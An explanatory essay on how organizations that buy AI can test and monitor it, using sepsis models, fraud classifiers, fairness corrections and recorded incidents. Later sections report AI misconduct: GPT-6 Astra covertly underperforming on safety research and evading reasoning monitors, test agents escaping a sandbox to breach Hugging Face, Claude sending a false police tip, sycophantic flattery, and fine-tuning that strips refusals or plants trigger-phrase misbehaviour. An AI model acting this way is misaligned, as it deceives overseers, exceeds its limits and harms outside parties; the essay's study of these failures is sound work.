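In 2018 the health records vendor Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in hospitals. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Researchers at the University of Michigan compared those scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. They needed the scores and the hospital's own records, but not the model's code or training data.

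*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, while Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The model raised an alert in 18 percent of hospital stays and still missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. About 12 percent of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

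Much of the gap came from different definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by flagging patients whom doctors have already begun to treat. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). That would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss even more cases, and the AUC would stay at 0.63 because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

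Later work on the same version got similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined outside evaluations of several Epic tools.

| What the Epic tool predicts | Epic's AUC | Combined AUC in outside studies | Number of outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
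| Sudden deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The deterioration score did about as well as Epic reported, so these results don't show that vendors always exaggerate. The shortfall for readmissions is small, and part of it comes from studies of unusual groups, such as outpatients on intravenous antibiotics, for whom the tool was little better than guessing. A single buyer can also learn less from averages than it might expect. At nine hospitals in one network, the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even a result from another hospital in the network would have been a poor guide.

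The 0.63 figure is for the first version of Epic's model. The second version, released in 2022, lets each health system train the model further on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version in a test on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same systems. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 percent of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

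That study also excluded sepsis cases that began in the first hour when a blood count was missing, because Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the scores then. These made up between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. All four health systems had retrained the model before using it, so the results don't show how well it works as delivered. Even so, the new version outperformed the old one at every site, and more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old one in August 2025.

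Mass General Brigham, a hospital group based in Boston, trained the second version on about 250,000 of its own patient visits, then tested it for more than five months in 2024 before any doctor saw a score. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) reports AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for the same model on the same 198,494 visits, under three standard definitions of sepsis. For the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 when the analysis counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, since such an order suggests that the doctor already suspected sepsis. A buyer can therefore evaluate a model thoroughly on its own data without seeing inside it, but has to decide for itself what counts as a correct answer.

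A model can also be worth having even if it is less accurate than advertised. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) studied a vendor's model in two emergency departments that had adapted it to their own workflows. The model was less accurate than the vendor had reported, and the researchers pointed to differences in routines, record-keeping and patients. But they also took account of when alerts arrived in practice, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the adaptation alone.

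After the alerts began, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. Antibiotics came about ten minutes sooner, a borderline statistically significant difference, and the death rate fell from 6 to 4 percent, which could be due to chance. The study compared the periods before and after the alerts began, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. But a hospital that looked only at the accuracy figures might have switched off a useful tool.

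### A test with a computing bill under $2.50

Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026), in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, argue against the common claim that small buyers can't afford to evaluate AI. The sepsis evaluations support that claim because they used hundreds of thousands of patient records and teams of specialists, but the paper uses a much smaller test for Nigerian financial technology firms. Nigeria's central bank requires financial institutions to use automated systems against money laundering and fraud, but it doesn't specify how to test an AI system before buying it.

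The researchers wrote 150 messages: 66 in the style of genuine alerts from Nigerian banks and payment apps, 58 scams, and 26 that were only suspicious. They had six commercial models sort the messages, and also sent each model 160 requests for fraudulent material, such as a fake bank alert. They ran both tests with no instructions, with general safety instructions, and with instructions that named Nigerian institutions and described local fraud. The results for two of the models show why both tests were necessary.

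| Instructions | Mistral Small: genuine messages flagged | Mistral Small: fraud requests fulfilled | GPT-4o mini: genuine messages flagged | GPT-4o mini: fraud requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 82% | 78% |
| General safety | 45% | 3% | 39% | 4% |
| Nigerian | 48% | 1% | 48% | 6% |

With general instructions, customers would still have seen these models reject about two in five genuine messages. A firm that checked only whether the models refused to write scams would have missed this and thought the instructions had nearly solved the problem. Other models did much better. With the Nigerian instructions, Grok 3 Mini flagged 9 percent of genuine messages and missed 3 percent of scams. Llama 3.3 70B flagged only 6 percent of genuine messages but missed 26 percent of scams. Switching models worked better than rewriting the instructions for Mistral Small or GPT-4o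 mini.

Uduimoh and colleagues argue that general safety benchmarks can't reveal these false alarms. None of the benchmarks they reviewed contains Nigerian bank messages, and the only one with a fraud category tests what a model writes, not how it judges a message. Their description of the benchmarks is convincing, but they didn't test messages from banks in other countries, so they can't show that the fault is specific to Nigeria. A model that flags 85 percent of Nigerian alerts when it has no instructions might also flag most American ones.

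The test was also small, and the researchers wrote the messages themselves. The apparent rise from 39 to 48 percent for GPT-4o mini is a difference of six messages. All six models are much less capable than the best ones now available, so a firm choosing a model today would have to repeat the test.

Repeating the test would cost little in computing, since API charges for all 5,580 answers came to less than $2.50. That figure excludes labor. A specialist in Nigerian financial fraud reviewed every label, and the team made 24 corrections. One person graded 2,880 answers to the fraud requests, which would take 24 hours at 30 seconds each. The researchers have published the sorted messages, so another Nigerian firm could skip part of this work, but an insurer in another country would have to write its own test.

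*Moving beyond the benchmarks* is less optimistic about hospitals, because a small one may never see enough cases of a rare condition to measure how well a model detects it. The paper suggests that similar hospitals pool their data, that hospitals limit AI to common conditions, and that vendors supply ready-made testing tools. It also questions whether hospitals that can't test AI safely should use it at all.

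For the insurer with the claims assistant, the choice of cases matters more than the computing bill. Suppose claims for gradual water damage make up 5 percent of the total and the update wrongly refuses a fifth of them, which gives the same 400 households a year. A test on 100 old claims of this kind would find about 20 wrongful refusals, while a test on 200 typical claims would find about two. An experienced claims manager could probably list the exclusions that cause the most disputes, so the insurer can afford this test if the software firm lets it run old claims through the new version. Neither the insurer nor the developer can afford to look for every fault that nobody has thought of.

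### Correcting predictions from outside

A buyer that finds a fault can complain to the vendor, stop using the system or adjust the results itself. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested the last option for colleges that buy early warning systems. These systems predict which students are unlikely to finish their programs, so that advisers can contact them. If the system wrongly predicts that a struggling student will succeed, no adviser calls, and if it wrongly predicts failure, an adviser spends time on a student who is doing well.

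The researchers had records from a public college in Ontario but couldn't experiment on its vendor's live system, so they trained a stand-in of the same general type and treated it as closed. They applied six correction methods to its predictions and measured the results on 42,138 student records they had set aside. Most of the methods used only the predictions, each student's demographic group and past outcomes, all of which a college would have.

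Before any correction, the stand-in predicted success for 92 percent of international students and 76 percent of domestic students. Two of the methods were meant to help the disadvantaged group, which the researchers' versions assumed was the smallest one. The smallest group was international students, who already received more favorable predictions. One method widened the gap from 16 to 21 percentage points. The other changed 706 predictions, all for international students. Among international students who did not complete their programs, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56 to 77 percent, so fewer of them would have received help.

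A third method nearly eliminated a gap between men and women by predicting success for almost everyone. It missed 84 percent of the struggling women, up from 56 percent, and 73 percent of the struggling men, up from 41 percent. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", because a fairness score on the college's dashboard improves while struggling students become harder to see. A fourth method equalized the predictions by flagging about half of all students, far more than advisers could contact. The last two methods made little difference.

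McConvey and colleagues attribute these failures largely to procurement, which keeps the buyer away from the model's design. Their experiment only partly supports this, because it had no comparison group that retrained the model and so can't show how much better the vendor would have done. If groups of students succeed at different rates, no method can make the predictions fair by every common definition at once, even with full access to the model.

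The harmful assumption about group size also came from the researchers' implementation of the methods, and they found the harm using information a college could use. When they instead treated the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged, one of the two methods narrowed the gap to 9 points but missed more struggling domestic students, and the other changed no predictions. The results come from one college and a stand-in that may not match the vendor's system, so the exact percentages probably won't hold elsewhere.

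A buyer should therefore test a correction as carefully as the original system. Adjusting predictions after the fact mostly moves errors from one group to another, because it adds little information about which students need help. A college that wants fewer errors overall needs better data or a better model. If it mainly wants to help more students, hiring another adviser may do more than any of the six methods.

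### How fine-tuning can weaken safety training

Some buyers can retrain the model. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues did so with the sepsis model, and it performed well afterwards. Fine-tuning a language model carries an additional risk, because it can weaken the developer's training to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes the same weights as that training did, and new examples without refusals do nothing to preserve the behavior.

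In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, removed most of the model's safeguards. More important for an honest buyer, fine-tuning the model on an ordinary public dataset of harmless instructions and answers raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from about 5 percent to nearly a third. Developers can screen customers' training data for harmful examples, but screening would have found few or none in that dataset.

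In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This effect disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a class. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only if a particular phrase appeared in the request, so a test without that phrase would have missed the misbehavior.

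These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and the size of the effect will differ in newer ones. But they show that a buyer could overlook weakened refusals after fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write better summaries will test the summaries. To find out whether the training weakened the model's refusals, it also has to send the model dangerous requests before and after. That test is inexpensive, and the hospital may be the only party able to notice the problem, since the developer never tested the modified model. In Europe, fine-tuning can also make the buyer legally responsible as a provider.

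### When the supplier changes a tested system

A supplier can make a buyer's test results outdated by updating the system. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84 to 51 percent. The share of programming answers that would run directly fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the new version added formatting marks around the code. The code itself was not necessarily worse, but a customer's software that ran the answers automatically would have broken.

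An update that improves a model can also cause problems. Epic's second sepsis model was more accurate than the first at all four health systems, but the same score could mean different things in different versions or at different hospitals. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. The 2021 study had used a threshold of 6 for the first version. A hospital that installed the new model and kept its old threshold, or copied another hospital's, could have received far too many alerts or far too few.

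OpenAI tested whether its language models would go beyond an authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra could evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed it to. A buyer that had designed its controls around Sol's faults would have to reconsider them for Astra.

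Repeating a test takes much less work than designing it, because the cases and correct answers already exist. If the insurer gets no notice of updates, it could run the same 100 water-damage claims through the assistant every night and compare the recommendations with the previous night's. Some answers will vary by chance, but 20 new refusals would stand out. The insurer would learn of the change within a day, though it would still depend on the software firm to restore the old version.

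### Which alignment faults a buyer could detect

Buyers can't do alignment training themselves, but they might be able to detect when it has failed. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a difficult example. OpenAI's staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research, without saying that it was holding back. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as capability research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

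Astra did worse work on some tasks without telling anyone, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop in quality was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI argues that an open refusal would have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

OpenAI studied its own research tasks, not its customers' work, so any conclusion about buyers is an inference. A buyer could repeat the main comparison, which requires only sending tasks and grading the results. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 16 percent, the buyer would need about 490 independently graded items under each description. That is feasible for short tasks but expensive for tasks that take an agent hours.

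Knowing what to compare is harder. OpenAI's staff had already seen suspicious behavior, while an insurer would have to guess what to test. It might suspect, for example, that a model that leans against refusing claims reads a file less thoroughly when asked for reasons to refuse than when asked for reasons to pay. It could test this by submitting the same files with both requests. But a buyer that saw only the 10 percent result would probably conclude that the tasks were difficult.

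Some alignment faults are easier to find. If a model regularly gives wrong answers to questions whose correct answers the buyer knows, the buyer's own tests will reveal the errors, whether they come from poor training, lack of ability or deliberate underperformance. The buyer doesn't need to know the cause to stop using the model. But any test the buyer can afford will probably miss a fault that appears once in 100,000 cases or only after a particular phrase.

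Faults that disappear during testing are also hard to catch. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that the model's awareness of being tested limited what Apollo's test results could show, according to the AI news site Transformer. Buyers may have an advantage because they can test with real work. In a silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham, the system would process live claims as it would in normal use, so a language model would have little evidence that it was being tested.

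If an insurer found such a fault, it could switch models, limit the assistant to simpler work or send the matched cases to the software firm. The model's developer could then reproduce the fault and might be able to correct it through further training. But even with the weights, the training records and the suspicions of its own staff, OpenAI traced the growth of Astra's gap to reinforcement learning without finding the exact cause.

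## Who noticed, who could stop the system and who paid in recorded incidents

Few buyers test as thoroughly as these research teams did, so a fault in a purchased system is often found only after release, possibly by someone other than the buyer. Six incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of who finds such faults. Three involved AI from a vendor: a hiring chatbot, a sales chatbot and an update to ChatGPT. In the fourth, a company ran an AI system it had built itself. In the last two, the affected organizations had not bought the AI.

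A model failure, in which the model gives a bad answer or takes a bad action, is different from a security failure, in which an outsider gets into the product around the model. A buyer can have almost any competent security firm check a product's passwords and access rights, but usually has to wait for the developer to deal with a fault in the model.

### Two chatbots with ordinary security failures

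Many McDonald's franchisees screen job applicants on the website McHire with a chatbot named Olivia, which the vendor Paradox.ai built and hosts. On June 30, 2025, two independent security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, reported that they could open applicants' records and chat histories. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1179* puts the number of exposed applicants at 64 million and traces the discovery to a Reddit thread in a forum for minor annoyances. The companies fixed the flaws within a day of the report. According to Paradox.ai, outsiders had opened only five records.

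Both companies attributed the fault to Paradox.ai. Adversa AI's *McDonald’s AI Hiring chatbot Olivia by Paradox.ai Security Incident* quotes their statements to *Wired*, in which McDonald's complained of an "unacceptable vulnerability from a third-party provider" and Paradox.ai's chief legal officer said, "We own this." But the applicants had applied to McDonald's restaurants and had not chosen Paradox.ai. One of the flaws was a weak password, which McDonald's could probably have found by hiring testers to try to break in. Such a test needs no access to a model's weights or training data.

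Paradox.ai also called the lapse an isolated incident that did not affect its other customers. Krebs on Security (2025) reported other recent breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam. A vendor has an interest in describing a breach narrowly, so its other customers should ask for more than its public statement.

The second chatbot, Drift, talks to visitors on companies' websites. Salesloft, a sales-software firm, acquired it in 2024. Customers typically connect Drift to the records they keep with Salesforce. A hacker spent months exploring Salesloft's and Drift's systems before stealing the digital keys for those connections, according to The Record. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* places this exploration between March and June 2025. The hacker used the keys to copy customers' data from August 8 to 18, according to TechTarget.

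On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce canceled all the keys, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. The copying had ended two days earlier, according to TechTarget's dates. Google's researchers investigated the thefts and found that the thieves had not damaged the logs, so customers could check afterwards whether they had lost data. Before August 20, most customers had little reason to check, because Drift was supposed to be reading their data.

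BeyondMachines (2025) reports more than 700 affected organizations. According to a timeline by Cyber Management Alliance, notices went out between August 26 and 29, about a week after the cutoff, and the victims then had to replace their exposed passwords and keys. In early September, Salesloft took Drift offline for a security review, which also disabled the chatbots on its customers' websites. The customers lost data, staff time and, for a while, the product they had paid for. If their contracts capped damages, as most do, they could recover only part of these losses from Salesloft.

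Neither failure had anything to do with how well the chatbot's model worked. Buying AI can still make such breaches worse. An assistant is more useful when it can read more of a company's records, but that access also lets a thief who steals its keys take more. The regional insurer could limit this risk without the model company's help, for example by giving its claims assistant access only to open claims.

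AI developers also buy services from other companies. In November 2025, an attacker copied data about OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. According to BeyondMachines, the data included no chats, passwords or payment details. Mixpanel told OpenAI, and OpenAI then reported the breach. News of a failure tends to pass this way, from one company to the next along the chain of contracts.

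### A ChatGPT update that users noticed first

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users soon noticed the flattery, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28 and published its full explanation on May 2.

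This was a model failure. OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and the results looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and it believed this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, since rewarding approval can displace honest disagreement, which is harder to score.

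An organization whose staff used ChatGPT could have told them to stop using it, but only OpenAI could bring back the old version. OpenAI did so quickly, partly because the fault was easy to see. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in 100,000 had complained publicly, there would have been 5,000 complaints.

The insurer's water-damage error would not produce that reaction, because a wrongful refusal looks like any other refusal and each household sees only its own claim.

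### Waymo's pause on freeway rides

Waymo develops the software for its driverless taxis and runs the service, so it is both developer and deployer. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

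The company could do this without a supplier's agreement. It could also limit the scope of the pause, and its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Drift's customers had no comparable choice when Salesloft took the whole product offline.

Although Waymo built the system, the state's ban came before the company's nationwide pause. Building the system also did not guarantee a quick repair. By November 30, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to the car site Carscoops. A taxi company that had bought the same software could also have kept its cars off freeways if the vendor had provided a setting for that, but it would have had to wait for the vendor to correct the driving.

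### Two organizations that had not bought the AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for it. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly looking for answers to the test.

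Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and hired outside specialists. On July 16 it said in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It still did not know who was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and its staff connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

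OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also reached five customer datasets.

OpenAI could have acted much sooner. An internal team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, nearly eight weeks before the decisive alert. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the security team rebuilt it without realizing that agents had been using it to exchange messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several missed signs, and OpenAI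 has conceded that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

All these signs were inside a single company that had built the models, owned the test environment and could switch both off. Building a system in-house therefore does not remove the lack of information that hampers buyers, because the same gap can occur between one developer's teams. But only OpenAI could fix the underlying model failure. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and no security repair at Hugging Face could have corrected that.

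Suppliers' safety filters also hindered Hugging Face's response. The company first tried to analyze the intruders' activity with leading models through commercial APIs, but the filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack material and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

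Hugging Face advises defenders to have their own capable model ready before an incident, though it does not oppose such filters. This advice is sensible for a technology company, but a regional insurer probably couldn't run a model well. It would do better to arrange help from a security firm in advance or ask its supplier for approved access.

The second organization was the Philadelphia police department. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions Claude took on real websites during evaluations and internal work. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

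The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did the police little harm. They still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The police could discard the tip but could not stop the model from sending more. A victim that suffers little harm has little reason to investigate where a bad message came from, which leaves detection to the developer.

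### How the work was divided in each case

| Incident and type of failure | Who noticed | Who could stop it | Who repaired it | Who told those affected | How long it took | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradox.ai, 2025 (security) | Outside researchers | Paradox.ai | Paradox.ai | The researchers, publicly | Fixed within a day of the report | Applicants, through exposure of their data |
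| Drift, 2025 (security) | Unclear; Salesloft and Salesforce acted first | Salesloft and Salesforce; each customer could disconnect Drift | Salesloft; customers replaced their own passwords and keys | Salesloft, Salesforce and Google | 12 days from first theft to cutoff, then about a week to notices | Mostly customers |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 (model) | Users | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | 3 days to start of rollback, 7 to full explanation | Users who followed bad advice |
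| Waymo, 2026 (model or surrounding software) | Probably police on the road | Waymo and the state | Waymo | Waymo and the state, publicly | Pause followed the state's ban | Waymo, in lost rides |
| Hugging Face, 2026 (model and security) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face on its own machines; OpenAI at the source | Each company repaired its own systems | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Almost 8 weeks from first sign to OpenAI's decisive alert | Hugging Face first; liability undecided |
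| False police tip, 2026 (model) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic restricted internet access | Anthropic | About 2 months | Police, in staff time |

In the three cases with a vendor, no buying organization is known to have found the fault first. The vendor could always stop the system, and usually did within days of learning that something was wrong. Most of the delay came before that. The intruder had been in Drift's systems since March, OpenAI's first sign of trouble came in May, and the false tip went undetected for about two months. Spending on monitoring would therefore have helped more in these cases than spending on a better off switch, which would have made little difference.

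In the two security cases, buyers could still have limited the damage by testing the website's defenses or restricting what the chatbot could read. Their only option with the ChatGPT update was to stop using ChatGPT.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents, claiming that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, misled the public about its safety practices and then obstructed his investigation. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

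OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to its published technical report, the independent investigation it commissioned and the safeguards it had since strengthened. No court has ruled on the claims.

California wants up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which would hardly change the behavior of a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every Californian whom a safety statement misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

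Under California law, the penalties would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face. The state is also asking for restitution, but Xinhua describes this as covering money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained. Hugging Face's spending on specialists and new machines did not go to OpenAI, so it would probably have to sue for that money itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said he believes there was no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability.

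If Hugging Face did sue, it might be better placed than a customer. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes the businesses that buy its services, but a cap normally binds only those who agreed to it. An organization with no contract could therefore recover more than a customer that the agents harmed in the same way.

*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would serve that aim more directly than the penalties, but it would not settle who pays when a purchased system fails, which is the question behind Moffatt and Mobley.

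### Why the cases cannot show how common failures are

These incidents are a selection, so they can't be used to estimate how often purchased AI fails. They became public because outsiders could see the fault, a company chose to publish it, or a government got involved. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is well known only because one passenger pursued a claim for a few hundred dollars, which most people who get a wrong answer from a chatbot presumably don't do.

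The California lawsuit gives a rough idea of how many incidents can go undisclosed. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents it knew about. The share may differ for products in customers' hands, where the developer sees less.

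Security failures are probably overrepresented in the public record too, because researchers look for them and laws often require notification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that purchased AI products have 100 security failures and 1,000 model failures in a year, and that half of the security failures but only one in 100 of the model failures become public. The public record would then contain 50 security failures and 10 model failures, so security failures would appear five times as common as model failures when they were actually one-tenth as common.

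Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how much a system is used. Waymo records the miles its cars drive, so it can calculate how often they are in injury crashes. In its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Nobody has similar figures for hiring chatbots or claims assistants. To find out whether purchased systems fail more often than self-built ones, researchers would need to know how many decisions each kind makes and search both equally hard for errors.

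### Who must report an incident, and who is told

Mandatory reports could fill part of this gap, but under the main AI laws, they go to governments, not buyers. The table also includes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for comparison.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Does the buyer hear about it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Not under this article |
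| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of one of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model (one trained with very large computing power) | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
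| GDPR | Company responsible for personal data; a supplier that handles the data for it | The company tells the data protection authority; the supplier tells the company | Company: 72 hours, where feasible; supplier: without undue delay | Yes |

Article 73 covers incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or probably did. The time limits run from when the provider or the deployer learns of the incident. A deployer that identifies an incident must immediately tell the provider, then the authority and any importer or distributor.

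The duty will have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply in December 2027. Even then, Article 73 won't require a provider to warn its other customers. A separate article requires a provider that believes its system violates the Act to correct it and, where applicable, inform deployers. But a system can make a serious mistake while complying with the Act, and the provider is the first to judge whether its system complies.

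Article 55 already applies, but The Next Web points out that its duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, so its smaller part in the intrusion might count if the harm was serious enough to meet the definition.

SB 53 didn't cover the intrusion either. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California officials, the incident fell below the reporting threshold. Under the law, as enacted in 2025, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls is reportable only if it happens outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who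 wrote the law, thinks it was a mistake to adopt this narrower version instead of his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the intrusion. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states with laws on incident reporting by developers of the most powerful models. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A lower reporting threshold would help, but it would also give officials more reports to sort through.

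More reports to the state would not necessarily help buyers. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. A customer can't tell from that summary whether its own supplier's model was involved. Confidentiality does make developers more willing to report details, and it keeps details that could help attackers from becoming public.

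The GDPR comes closest to what a buyer needs, because it requires a supplier that handles personal data for a customer to tell the customer about a breach, whether or not their contract mentions one. The rule works because both companies can recognize a data breach. A supplier may not know, however, that a change in its model has harmed a customer. None of the four rules requires a company to report an incident it hasn't noticed.

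The insurer's water-damage error would fall outside all four. Handling home-insurance claims isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act, the error injured nobody, and no personal data leaked. The software firm could discover the fault, correct it and tell none of its ten insurers, and the households would never learn why their claims had failed. If the insurer wants to be told, it has to require that in its contract. A useful clause would require the firm to give notice within 72 hours of discovering any fault that may have changed the assistant's recommendations, and to list the dates and versions affected so that the insurer knows which refusals to reopen.
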